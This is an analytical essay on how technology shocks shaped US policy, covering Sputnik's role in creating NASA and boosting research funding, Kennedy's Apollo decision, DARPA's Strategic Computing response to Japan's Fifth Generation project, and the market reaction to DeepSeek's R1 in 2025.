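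NASA opened on 1 October 1958 and took over all of NACA, including its 8,000 employees, yearly budget of 100 million dollars, three large laboratories and two smaller test sites, according to the reference work American Foreign Relations. Most of the new agency therefore already existed. NACA had worked on rocket planes since 1946, but it mainly did research for others to use. NASA had authority to develop, launch and manage spacecraft itself, which no civilian agency had done before. NACA might have moved gradually into space work without Sputnik, but it is hard to see Congress giving it a national programme in under four months unless something had frightened or excited members of Congress.

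The law also undid much of what McElroy had just achieved. Goldstein's article *DARPA's 60-Year Space Adventure* calls ARPA the country's first real space agency, but it was the only one for less than eight months, and then it began to lose its programmes. ARPA had started a weather satellite called TIROS in 1958 and passed it to NASA in 1959. It had also paid Wernher von Braun's team to design a large booster, which NASA later developed into the Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon.

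ARPA's first director, Roy Johnson, a business executive with no technical background, fought to keep a large military space programme, including plans to put men in orbit. His outspokenness annoyed Eisenhower. A 1958 law reorganizing the Defense Department created a director of defence research and engineering, who outranked Johnson, and the post went to ARPA's chief scientist, Herbert York. In September 1959 Defense Secretary McElroy gave the Air Force the job of launching military satellites, and Johnson left later that year. ARPA had lost most of its space work by 1960, and its budget had shrunk to about 200 million dollars by fiscal 1961.

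Writers on ARPA describe this loss differently. Van Atta writes in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that ARPA's space mission was spun off within a year "to become NASA", but he leaves out the 8,000 people who came from NACA. SpaceNews quotes a 1975 study that found virtually all of NASA's 1960s programme was "on paper in ARPA by the summer and fall of 1958". ARPA commissioned that study and had an interest in stressing what it had given away, and plans on paper cost little compared with the rockets NASA went on to build. But the transfers of TIROS and the booster give the claim some support.

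ARPA survived by taking on other problems. It continued its research on missile defence and rocket fuels, and added the detection of nuclear tests. In 1960 it began funding university laboratories in materials science, starting with Cornell, Pennsylvania and Northwestern. Its support for computing, which led to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, began after it had lost the space work it was given in response to Sputnik. This weakens the claim that the internet was a result of Sputnik.

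### The education act and the National Science Foundation

Of these measures, the education act most clearly had origins before the launch. Eisenhower had wanted federal money to build classrooms for the children of the baby boom, but his bills had run into amendments that would have tied the money to desegregation. After Little Rock, another attempt in 1958 looked hopeless. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had agreed before Sputnik that it was hopeless, and that the president had asked why they could not do something to "step up the teaching of mathematics and science" instead.

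Folsom recalled this years later and may have overstated his foresight. But the political motive he described did exist before 4 October, because the Little Rock crisis had begun in September. By the time Folsom took his plan to the cabinet, the satellite was in orbit and Eisenhower wanted to stop Congress from going too far. Eisenhower later wrote that some alarmed citizens wanted to turn nearly every student into a scientist or engineer.

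Eisenhower sent the plan to Congress on 27 January 1958. It would cost 1.6 billion dollars over four years and included 10,000 scholarships a year for students who could not afford college, grants to the states for teaching science and mathematics, fellowships for future college teachers and money for modern languages. Eisenhower called it an emergency programme that bore directly on national security. He promised that the federal government would assist state, local and private efforts without controlling them.

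Most members of Congress wanted to be seen doing something about Soviet technology, and they argued mainly over the scholarships. The House removed them and put the 120 million dollars they would have cost into low-interest student loans. The Senate voted for 23,000 scholarships but accepted the House version when the two chambers negotiated a final text. Eisenhower had been uneasy about the scholarships and was content to drop them. He signed the act on 2 September.

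Public opinion may have helped the education act. When the pollster Claude Robinson asked people why the United States was behind in missiles, 69 percent blamed science education, 63 percent blamed rivalry between the services and 39 percent blamed Eisenhower's leadership. Respondents could clearly give more than one reason, so the figures show which explanations people found plausible but give little indication of which one they thought mattered most.

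Kingdon's account of policy windows fits the education act better than it fits ARPA or NASA. A department already had a proposal, its earlier bill had no chance of passing, and Sputnik gave members from both parties and all regions a reason to support the proposal. Without Sputnik, the administration would probably still have sent Congress a bill on mathematics and science, but it is much less certain that Congress would have passed it, given its treatment of the classroom bills.

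The administration's plan also asked for more money for the National Science Foundation, the agency that pays for basic research in universities. The foundation would use it to train more teachers, improve science courses and award more graduate fellowships. Before the launch, Congress had appropriated about 40 million dollars for the foundation for fiscal 1958. It appropriated about 134 million for fiscal 1959.

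The National Science Foundation's budget had begun to rise before Sputnik. Congress increased its appropriation from about 16 million dollars in fiscal 1956 to 40 million in fiscal 1957 because it was already worried about Soviet advances in training scientists. Sputnik restarted the rise after a one-year stall and made it much steeper. Even so, the extra 94 million dollars was small next to government spending on weapons development.

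### How much money did Sputnik add?

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant* gives federal obligations for research and development back to fiscal 1955. They totalled 2,533 million dollars that year and 3,932 million in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before the launch. By fiscal 1960 the total had nearly doubled from its 1957 level, to 7,552 million. Crediting Sputnik with the whole increase would put its effect at 3.6 billion dollars.

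But the total was already rising quickly, and the answer depends on how one assumes it would have continued. From 1955 to 1957 obligations grew by 55 percent, or about 25 percent a year. In dollars, the increase was about 700 million a year. The table shows two projections from 1957, one continuing the percentage growth and the other the yearly dollar increase, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Actual obligations | 25 percent growth continued | 700 million a year continued |
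|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 3,932 | 3,932 | 3,932 |
| 1958 | 4,570 | 4,899 | 4,632 |
| 1959 | 6,694 | 6,104 | 5,331 |
| 1960 | 7,552 | 7,605 | 6,031 |

Projecting spending from its earlier growth rate suggests that Sputnik had added nothing by 1960, since actual spending was about 50 million dollars below the projection. Projecting from the earlier dollar increase suggests that it had added about 1.5 billion, even though both methods use the same two years of history and the same actual figures.

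The gap opens because a steady percentage produces ever larger dollar increases. The choice hardly matters over one year, but over three it changes the projection by nearly 1.6 billion dollars. Neither method is obviously right. Weapons programmes cost far more once they move from design to flight tests, as the missiles were doing in 1957, so it would be odd to expect the same dollar increase each year. Yet no budget can grow by 25 percent a year for long. Continued to 1965, that rate gives nearly 23 billion dollars, but the government spent 14.6 billion that year, with the Moon programme near its height. The projection would therefore mean that Sputnik and the space race had cut federal research by more than a third.

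Two years are too few to establish a trend in spending. Obligations rose 18 percent in fiscal 1956 and 32 percent in fiscal 1957, a difference that the 25 percent average hides. Obligations in 1960 would be about 6.5 billion dollars if growth continued at the 1956 rate, and about 9 billion at the 1957 rate.

The starting figure is also uncertain. The National Science Board's *Federal obligations for R&D and R&D plant, by type of work* (2018) matches the other series from fiscal 1956 to 1977, but for 1955 it gives 2,045 million dollars where the other gives 2,533 million. With the lower figure, growth before Sputnik was nearly 39 percent a year, and the projection for 1960 rises to about 10.5 billion. Starting in 1953 instead lowers the projection to about 6.7 billion, because spending dipped in 1954, after the Korean War. A longer baseline smooths out unusual years, but it also includes a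 war that had ended, so it cannot settle the question either.

Federal payments for research doubled in a single year, from 3,188 million dollars in fiscal 1958 to 6,384 million in fiscal 1959, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. Nearly all of the rise was in defence. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon began to count more of its spending as research, in which case the doubling was mostly a change in bookkeeping rather than a response to Sputnik. Payments normally trail commitments, and the gap between them should widen when commitments rise fast, but in defence it shrank from about 1.3 billion dollars to about 200 million.

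The timing of the obligations is better evidence of Sputnik's effect than the total for 1960. Fiscal 1959 was the first year whose budget Eisenhower sent to Congress after the launch. Obligations rose by 46 percent that year, compared with 16 percent the year before and 13 percent the year after, and were 0.6 to 1.4 billion dollars above the two trend projections in the table. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase went to development, which means building and testing particular systems, and about 6 percent to basic research. Basic research obligations rose by 39 percent in fiscal 1959, up from 28 percent the year before, but they had risen by 58 percent in fiscal 1956, before the launch.

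The launch seems to have changed the mix of spending as well. If defence and civilian research had each kept growing at its 1955–1957 rate, defence spending would have reached about 6.4 billion dollars in fiscal 1960 and civilian spending about 1.2 billion. Actual defence spending was 300 million dollars below that projection, and civilian spending was about 240 million above it. The higher civilian figure is consistent with the creation of NASA, although the two-year baseline makes these projections weak too.

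Obligations in fiscal 1958 also suggest that the lower projection is closer to the truth. They came in below both lines in the table, even though most of that year fell after the launch. Charles Wilson, McElroy's predecessor, had tightly limited the Pentagon's research and dismissed satellites as "scientific boondoggles", and in 1957 Congress had cut Eisenhower's defence request. Growth was therefore probably slowing when Sputnik went up, which would make Sputnik's effect larger than the 25 percent projection implies. How much larger depends on what the Pentagon had planned, before October 1957, to spend in fiscal 1959 and 1960.

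## Gagarin, the Bay of Pigs and the decision to go to the Moon

Eisenhower was president for more than three years after Sputnik's launch in 1957, but he refused to pay for a Moon landing and left office in January 1961 without ordering one. John Kennedy ordered it in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth and five weeks after the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs failed. Even so, people often trace the Apollo programme straight back to Sputnik. *Sputnik Fever* (2014), an article in the magazine Distillations, goes in one paragraph from the 1957 launch to 1966, when NASA took 4.4 percent of the federal budget.

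### Eisenhower's refusal

NASA chose the Moon as a goal before any president did. John Logsdon, in *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans*, recounts that by mid-1959 a NASA committee had concluded that astronauts should go there once Project Mercury had shown that people could survive spaceflight. The agency's first long-range plan, finished that December, projected a landing after 1970.

Eisenhower's science advisers set up a panel under the chemist Donald Hornig to examine these plans. It found that science alone could not justify sending people into space. It estimated that a Moon landing would cost 26 to 38 billion dollars on top of the cost of the earlier flights around the Earth and the Moon, and could not happen until after 1975. When the National Security Council heard this on 20 December 1960, Eisenhower said he "couldn't care less whether a man ever reached the moon".

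Eisenhower was applying a rule his government had written down that January, that the United States would compete with the Soviets in space only through projects with military, scientific or technological value of their own. He thought a race to the Moon had too little. NASA's first head, Keith Glennan, was also cautious. In 1963 he ended his diary, which NASA later published, with an objection to the "crash" nature of Apollo, although he came to think that his conservative nature had clouded his vision.

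Kennedy took office without a bolder plan for space. His transition team, under the physicist Jerome Wiesner, criticized NASA's management and its emphasis on astronauts. Logsdon writes in *Planning for a Lunar Journey* that the new president's signals left it unclear even whether NASA would keep running a large programme of its own. James Webb, the lawyer Kennedy chose to head the agency, met him on 22 March 1961 and asked for bigger rockets and a new spacecraft. NASA wanted 308 million dollars. Kennedy granted 126 million, nearly all of it for rockets, and put off the rest until the autumn.

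### From Gagarin to the speech of 25 May

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Two days later Kennedy discussed the American response at the White House, and NASA began working out what a faster programme would cost. On 17 April about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days.

Accounts of the decision weigh Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs differently. Logsdon names the flight as the trigger and writes that Kennedy decided within days to enter the space race and win it. American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA’s Priorities*, an extract from a study by the historian Roger Launius, describes a more hesitant Kennedy, who first balked at a price of more than 20 billion dollars, then called in his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, during the invasion. *Is there a space program which we could win?*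 (2010), on the popular website Letters of Note, explicitly links the invasion to the decision and claims that the fiasco left Kennedy badly in need of a dramatic victory.

Gagarin's flight clearly started the review, since the White House meeting came three days before the landing in Cuba. The defeat may still have mattered, because Kennedy hesitated over the cost before it and asked for a list of options straight after it. The defeat had no bearing on who led in rockets, so it would have influenced him by making him want a success of some kind. His own papers from that week do not settle the question, and *Memorandum for Vice President* (Kennedy, 1961) mentions only space.

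In that memorandum, dated 20 April, Kennedy asked Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it, or with any other programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked about the cost and whether people were working 24 hours a day, but not what use any of the projects would have.

Johnson had been pressing for a bigger space effort since 1957, and he argued for one in his reply of 28 April, *Evaluation of Space Program* (Johnson, 1961). He wrote that other countries would side with whichever power looked like the eventual winner, and that they increasingly judged this by feats in space. He thought Americans might land on the Moon by 1966 or 1967. NASA estimated the extra cost at about 500 million dollars in the coming fiscal year and an average of 1 billion a year over ten years.

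The engineers had already compared the possible races. Dryden had answered Kennedy's questions on NASA's behalf in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* on 22 April. Wernher von Braun, whose rocket team had moved from the Army to NASA, gave his own opinion in a letter to Johnson a week later.

| Possible race | Dryden | Von Braun |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in orbit | No chance | Not a good chance |
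| Landing instruments on the Moon | The Soviets could do it now | A sporting chance |
| Flying a crew around the Moon | A chance, by 1966 | A sporting chance, 1965–66 |
| Landing a crew and bringing it back | A chance, about 1967 | An excellent chance, 1967–68 |

Von Braun preferred the hardest task, landing a crew on the Moon, because the United States could start nearly level with the Soviets and use its larger industry. The Soviets already had a rocket that could lift a small laboratory, but landing a crew and bringing it home required one about ten times as powerful as their best, which neither country had. Von Braun also suggested putting everything in the space programme that did not serve the landing "on the back burner".

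Webb was the most hesitant of those involved. On 3 May Johnson brought him together with Robert Kerr and Styles Bridges, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate space committee. Webb warned that it would be "a national disgrace" to start a big programme and then stop for lack of money. Johnson replied that Congress could only vote money a year at a time, as it did for a big dam, and that they would have to keep persuading it. He added that he was willing to wait a month for people "to get guts enough to make solid recommendations". Kerr said he would support the programme if the president was convinced and back out if he was not. The next day Overton Brooks (1961), who chaired the House space committee, wrote to Johnson in favour of a strong civilian programme.

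On 5 May Alan Shepard became the first American in space, on a short suborbital flight. Johnson wanted a recommendation before he left for Asia, so officials from NASA, the Pentagon and the budget office wrote one over the weekend. Webb and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, signed it on 8 May. They judged that the United States trailed the Soviets in spectacular flights and the rockets needed for them, but not in scientific or military uses of space. They recommended projects for the sake of prestige even where their other value was "marginal or economically unjustified", which reversed Eisenhower's rule. They admitted that they did not know what the Soviets intended, and wrote that if the Soviets reached the Moon first, "it is better for us to get there second than not at all".

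They also wanted tighter control, because they thought the defence boom of the 1950s had encouraged too many new firms and spread engineers too thinly, so more money alone might only raise costs. They asked for a single national space plan, with managers who could impose "painful cancellations and redirections". After Sputnik, by contrast, McElroy had turned down the idea of a Manhattan Project for space.

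Johnson passed the report on unchanged, and Kennedy approved it on 10 May. On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". In drafts of the speech, 1967 was a possible deadline. It was the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and many expected a spectacular Soviet feat in space that year. According to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, Webb suggested the later date to give NASA time to solve problems. Congress quickly voted the extra half billion dollars.

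### What the decision cost and how long it lasted

Apollo, unlike the Pentagon's research after Sputnik, can be compared with a costed plan from before the shock. Dryden put the ten-year space programme inherited from Eisenhower at 17.9 billion dollars. NASA had since recalculated it, with better backups, at 22.3 billion. Landing a crew on the Moon by about 1967 raised the total to 33.7 billion, mainly because the government would have to pay for the work in a shorter time. That is almost 16 billion more than the 17.9 billion estimate, but more than 4 billion of the increase came from recalculating the old plan, leaving about 11 billion to attribute to the shocks of April 1961.

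Even this baseline is uncertain. Eisenhower had never approved the most expensive parts of NASA's plan, so without Gagarin the agency might have received less than 22.3 billion. But Kennedy had already added money in March and had only deferred the spacecraft, so he might have approved more in the autumn anyway.

Congress gave NASA 964 million dollars in fiscal 1961. The table shows the agency's budget authority and spending in the years that followed, in millions of dollars. Budget authority, from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, is the amount Congress allows an agency to commit. Spending, from OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, is what the agency pays out, usually somewhat later.

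| Fiscal year | Budget authority | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1,825 | 1,257 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 2,552 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 4,171 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 5,092 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 5,934 |
| 1967 | 4,966 | 5,426 |
| 1968 | 4,587 | 4,722 |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 4,252 |
| 1970 | 3,746 | 3,752 |

NASA's budget authority peaked in 1965 and its spending in 1966, three years before Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in July 1969. By 1974 NASA was spending 45 percent less than in 1966, even before allowing for inflation. Some decline was natural because NASA had finished designing the rockets and spacecraft. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives Apollo's total from 1960 to 1973 as 25.8 billion dollars, about half of NASA's spending in those years and roughly 309 billion in 2025 prices.

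Apollo shifted federal research toward civilian work far more than the measures of 1958 had. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, civilian work made up 15 percent of research obligations in fiscal 1957 and 23 percent in fiscal 1961, which ended five weeks after Kennedy's speech. The share reached 45 percent in 1964 and peaked at 51 percent in 1966.

From fiscal 1961 to fiscal 1964, defence research grew by about 0.8 billion dollars, while civilian research grew by 4.3 billion and NASA's budget authority by 4.1 billion. NASA's budget also covered things other than research, but the agency must account for most of the civilian increase. The next military build-up reversed this shift towards civilian research, and by fiscal 1986, under Reagan, the civilian share had fallen to 31 percent.

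Kennedy had doubts about Apollo before its funding peaked. In April 1962 he gave it the highest national priority, but that November he turned down its manager Brainard Holmes's request for extra money to land sooner. Webb had persuaded him that the landing alone would not make the country pre-eminent in space. By then, according to NASA, there was no solid evidence of a Soviet lunar programme, and the Soviets had not yet committed to a landing. Washington had largely imagined the programme it was competing against, as it had with the missile gap.

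In September 1963 Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. Three weeks later the House voted to forbid spending on a joint expedition. In Logsdon's account, Kennedy's assassination in November ended any chance that the government would give up trying to land first.

### Why Kennedy could order it

Gagarin's flight prompted Kennedy to act in April 1961, but he could turn alarm into a project within six weeks only because much of the preparation was complete. NASA had existed for two and a half years and was already developing large rockets. A Moon landing was also an easy goal to state, and anyone could tell whether the country had achieved it. Sputnik contributed indirectly to Apollo because it led to the 1958 law that created NASA, without which Kennedy would have had no civilian space agency to give the job to.

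The costed plan mattered as much as the agency. Dryden could answer Kennedy's questions in two days because NASA had been studying a lunar landing since 1959. Seamans (2005), in the NASA-published history *Project Apollo*, dates another study, under the engineer George Low, to January 1961, with findings ready on 7 February, two months before Gagarin flew. Kingdon's idea that a shock brings forward an existing proposal fits Apollo well, except that the shock also changed the proposal's date and price.

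Kennedy also did not have to take the work away from anyone, because a Moon landing had no customers and no company was trying to do it at its own expense. But companies were already pursuing communications satellites, which the Webb–McNamara report also proposed speeding up. On 3 May Webb told the senators' meeting that seven companies had bid to build one for NASA and that Bell, the telephone company, would go ahead whether or not it won. The Federal Communications Commission had opened hearings two days earlier. NASA could add 50 million dollars to its own satellite work, but Bell had its own money, plans and customers, as the frontier labs do, and Washington had to deal with it through contracts and regulators.

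## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the US Strategic Computing programme

Companies held an even stronger position in computing than Bell did in communications satellites. In the 1950s the US government had more than half of the computers in use in the country and paid for about two-thirds of computer research. By 1975 it had 5 percent of the computers, and by 1979 it paid for 15 percent of the research. These figures come from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of a 1980s federal programme to build machines that could think. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), renamed from ARPA in 1972, ran the programme. It also commissioned the history, but withdrew its support before the book was finished.

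### What Japan announced

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which guided the country's industrial policy, announced a ten-year plan to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers. Engineers had defined the earlier generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. MITI defined the fifth by its abilities, which were to reason, understand ordinary language and translate it. Robert Cooper, then DARPA's director, thought translation was the main motive, because the language barrier always put Japan at a disadvantage with the West. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the American AI pioneer John McCarthy saw the plan as an attempt to break Japan's habit of copying foreign technology.

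Most computers of the time carried out one instruction after another. The Fifth Generation machines were to have many processors working at once on logic programs, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given that Kyoto is in Japan, that Japan is in Asia, and that a place in a country is also in that country's continent, the computer can conclude that Kyoto is in Asia. Engineers measured the speed of such machines in inferences, or steps of this kind, per second. American ones ran at about 10,000 in 1983.

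Work on the Fifth Generation began in 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo, staffed largely by researchers on loan from electronics companies. MITI ran a separate project for fast scientific computers, which foreigners easily confused with the Fifth Generation. Over ten years the Fifth Generation cost a little over 50 billion yen, which was about $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate but only about $200 million at the 1982 rate.

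### How Americans described the threat

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist whom DARPA had funded for years, visited Japan and wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) about the plan with the writer Pamela McCorduck. They warned that Japan was about to take over AI, an American invention. Lehmann-Haupt (1983), reviewing the book for the New York Times News Service, described it as pointing "with a trembling finger" at Japan's commitment. The magazine Creative Computing (1984) told readers that Japan's next "miracle product" would be knowledge, which it would package and sell as other nations sold energy or food. Feigenbaum also testified to a House committee, where he recommended DARPA as part of the American response and compared it to MITI.

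Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper in April 1983 that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper was asking for 50 million dollars to start a programme in fiscal 1984, and Battista recommended substantially more. Roland and Shiman trace much of the alarm in Congress to the book, but the alarm had other sources too. Battista spoke nearly four months before the review appeared, and he based his argument on what Japanese companies had done to American carmakers.

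Many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little". Cooper and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, both went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. Others were sincerely worried. Michael Dertouzos, who directed computer science research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that the Japanese would get American ideas to market first, and wrote to warn the heads of computer companies. Miller (2012), in a paper written in those years but posted online much later, suggested that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress.

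### What DARPA already wanted

Kahn had sought more money for computer research since before the Japanese announcement. Between 1975 and 1977 George Heilmeier, then DARPA's director, demanded practical results from AI researchers and cut back work that did not promise them. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of the computing office's budget in the early 1970s to 42 percent in fiscal 1980. When Kahn became head of the office in 1979, he made growth in its budget a condition of taking the job, and by 1982 the budget had reached $82 million. He thought chips, computers with many processors, and AI were ready for rapid progress, and in the autumn of 1981 he proposed a much larger programme to Cooper.

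The first written version of the plan, in September 1982, would have cost 648 to 730 million dollars over six years. Kahn justified it by competition with Japan. He claimed that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In the May 1983 draft, the rival was the Soviet Union. The final plan, that October, had "New-Generation" in its title, which echoed Japan's name for its own project. Every version had the same three fields of research and a first phase costing between 600 and 730 million dollars, which suggests that fear of Japan did not shape the programme's content.

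Yet Kahn first wrote the plan down eleven months after Japan's announcement. Earlier records show that he wanted more research money, but not that he had a programme of this size in mind. Cooper's admission is also a recollection from years later, when he may have enjoyed telling how he had handled Congress. Roland and Shiman identify four causes: Kahn's ideas, Ronald Reagan's defence build-up, the Japanese plan and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They consider it futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without any one of the four.

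Japan's plan probably mattered most in Congress, which worried about it more than the White House or the computer scientists did. Cooper had sounded out members privately, and they liked the idea but told him to bring a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Congress approved the Strategic Computing Initiative in the defence appropriations act that Reagan signed on 8 December 1983. The money came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget, so no established researcher lost funding, and few in the field objected.

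### Three machines for three services

Cooper's proposal to Congress included three military applications, which *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as intended to appeal to the services. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", a computer to help with navigation, communication and tactics. DARPA promised the Navy a battle management system that would estimate what the enemy was doing, simulate strikes and draft a plan of operations. The May draft had proposed an underwater vehicle, and the Army's application appeared only in the final version.

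All three depended on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying many if-then rules. One rule for the vehicle might have been to look for another route if the slope ahead was too steep. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at a rate of 7,000 a second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so the planners were counting on at least a seventyfold increase in speed.

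Kahn disliked promising particular machines by particular dates, which he compared to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. The managers of the three applications had to start designing systems before anyone had invented their most important parts. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System 360 computers, warned in a Defense Science Board report that young scientists would "beat fruitlessly on unripe real problems". A new group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, objected because it feared that DARPA would build weapons that could choose whom to kill without human control.

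### The budget as planned and as spent

The plan called for 50 million dollars in fiscal 1984, 95 million the next year and 150 million a year after that. The table shows the planned funding and the funding received, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Planned | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 116 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

Over these four years the programme received a little more than three-quarters of the planned amount. It lost funding in 1985 mainly because DARPA handed some of the work to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the deficit. He exempted missile defence, so the cuts fell harder on the rest of the Pentagon. The architecture programme, which was developing computers with many processors,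 shrank by more than a third within months. Congress also reserved $12 million of the 1986 funding for a computing centre at Syracuse University. Alarm about Japan had persuaded Congress to start the programme, but did not protect it when Congress wanted savings two years later.

DARPA's accounts list just over 1 billion dollars for Strategic Computing from fiscal 1983 to 1993, more than the agency's computing office had spent in its first two decades. They do not show whether this money was committed or paid out. Secret funds also moved into and out of the programme, and a former DARPA official thought they roughly cancelled out. Even allowing for this, the United States spent at least twice as much as Japan did on the Fifth Generation project, although the American total also covered chips and equipment for universities.

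### The industry's answer

Companies organised their own joint research without waiting for DARPA. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, invited eighteen industry leaders to Orlando, Florida, to discuss it. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. The joining fee was 150,000 dollars and later rose to a million. Members chose which projects to fund in chip design, computer architecture, software or chip packaging. For three years only the companies that had paid for a project could use its patents. Members put about 300 million dollars into MCC over its first eight years.

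Many MCC members did not want government money because it brought paperwork and interference. IBM and AT&T did not join, possibly because the Justice Department had only recently finished investigating them for monopoly. The government helped mainly by easing antitrust law. In 1984 Congress cut the damages that companies doing joint research could face in antitrust cases to a third of the usual level, and by 1991 companies had registered more than 173 such ventures. MCC closed in 2000.

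American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987, after Japanese companies had taken much of the market for memory chips. They were responding to lost sales, whereas MCC and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had responded to a forecast. Fourteen companies and DARPA shared the cost of improving American chip manufacturing, with the government paying about 100 million dollars a year. The companies in the consortium continued to make and sell their own chips.

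### What the two programmes left behind

The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with working parallel computers but no commercial success, and MITI gave the software away. The project advanced logic programming for machines with many processors and trained Japanese researchers, but ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster and cheaper. Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead in AI and software grew during those ten years. They give Strategic Computing only part of the credit, because American companies and other federal programmes also contributed and the Japanese had chosen a poor direction.

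Strategic Computing also had mixed results. The land vehicle passed obstacle-avoidance tests in 1987, but DARPA later cancelled it and the pilot's associate. Computer vision never became reliable enough for the vehicle, and the expert systems could not combine all the kinds of reasoning the plan required. The Navy's system did better. One of its programs tracked how ready ships in the Pacific were for new assignments, and did in ninety minutes what took the staff about fifteen hours. Speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their targets. Another program, DART, helped to plan military transport in the 1991 Gulf War, and its admirers claim that this alone repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim without giving figures.

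The programme's clearest technical success was in hardware. DARPA paid for computers such as Thinking Machines' Connection Machine, which showed that very large numbers of processors could work together, though they were hard to program. From the late 1980s the agency shifted its effort to "high performance computing", meaning fast machines for scientific calculation, and in 1991 Congress passed a law to support that work. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and few people noticed.

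Reviewers of Roland and Shiman's book disagree about what went wrong. The review *ARPA and SCI* suggests that many of the goals were premature. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no financial support, and wonders what the programme might have achieved by funding networks instead of AI. DARPA had kept networking, its most famous success, out of the programme until the late 1980s.

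### The four tests

Japan's plan helped to bring new money, but it explains only part of what followed, because Kahn was already campaigning for research money in 1981 and the defence budget was already rising. The new money went through DARPA, which Eisenhower had created after Sputnik, so Congress did not need to found an agency. The 1984 law gave companies more freedom to cooperate, but the government gained no new authority over them or over computing.

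Strategic Computing was more centrally directed in its plans than in practice. DARPA wanted to advance chips, computers and AI together so that progress in each would support the next, but in 1987 its computing office was running 153 projects at 91 institutions. Its managers tried at least eight ways of coordinating the work, and none lasted long. DARPA never tried to take over the leading companies, and its plans took little account of the personal computer, where private investment in research eventually far exceeded the programme's billion dollars. The funding lasted ten years, but DARPA gave up the goal of machine intelligence well before the end, and Congress never asked it to explain why.

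## DeepSeek's R1 release and the claim that it was a Sputnik moment

DeepSeek alarmed Americans with a finished model that they could try at once, not a plan like Japan's Fifth Generation project. The company released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. A week later, Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before.

### From V3 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

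DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released in late December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them on each piece of text, which saves computation. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company claimed that V3 performed comparably to leading American models and cost $5.576 million to train. AI researchers noticed, but investors hardly reacted.

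R1 reached far more people because DeepSeek also put it in a free chatbot app. On 21 January Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to invest 500 billion dollars in computing infrastructure for OpenAI, so the industry was already making huge investments when the alarm began. Marc Andreessen published his "Sputnik moment" post on Sunday, 26 January. The next morning, before the market opened, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that the app had reached the top of the App Store charts and that Nvidia's shares would probably open more than 10 percent down.

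Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 15 percent by midday, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025). *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that they closed down 16.86 percent, reducing the company's market value by 589 billion dollars. The previous record one-day loss, about 279 billion dollars, was also Nvidia's, according to The Edge Singapore.

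Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would need ever more of its chips. If a Chinese company could train a competitive model on fewer and weaker chips, that assumption looked doubtful. American AI companies also faced stiffer competition than investors had priced in. Nvidia praised R1 as "an excellent AI advancement".

Trump told House Republicans in Florida that evening that R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries", but he also welcomed it, because companies might now get the same results for less money. He talked about what companies should do and proposed no government programme.

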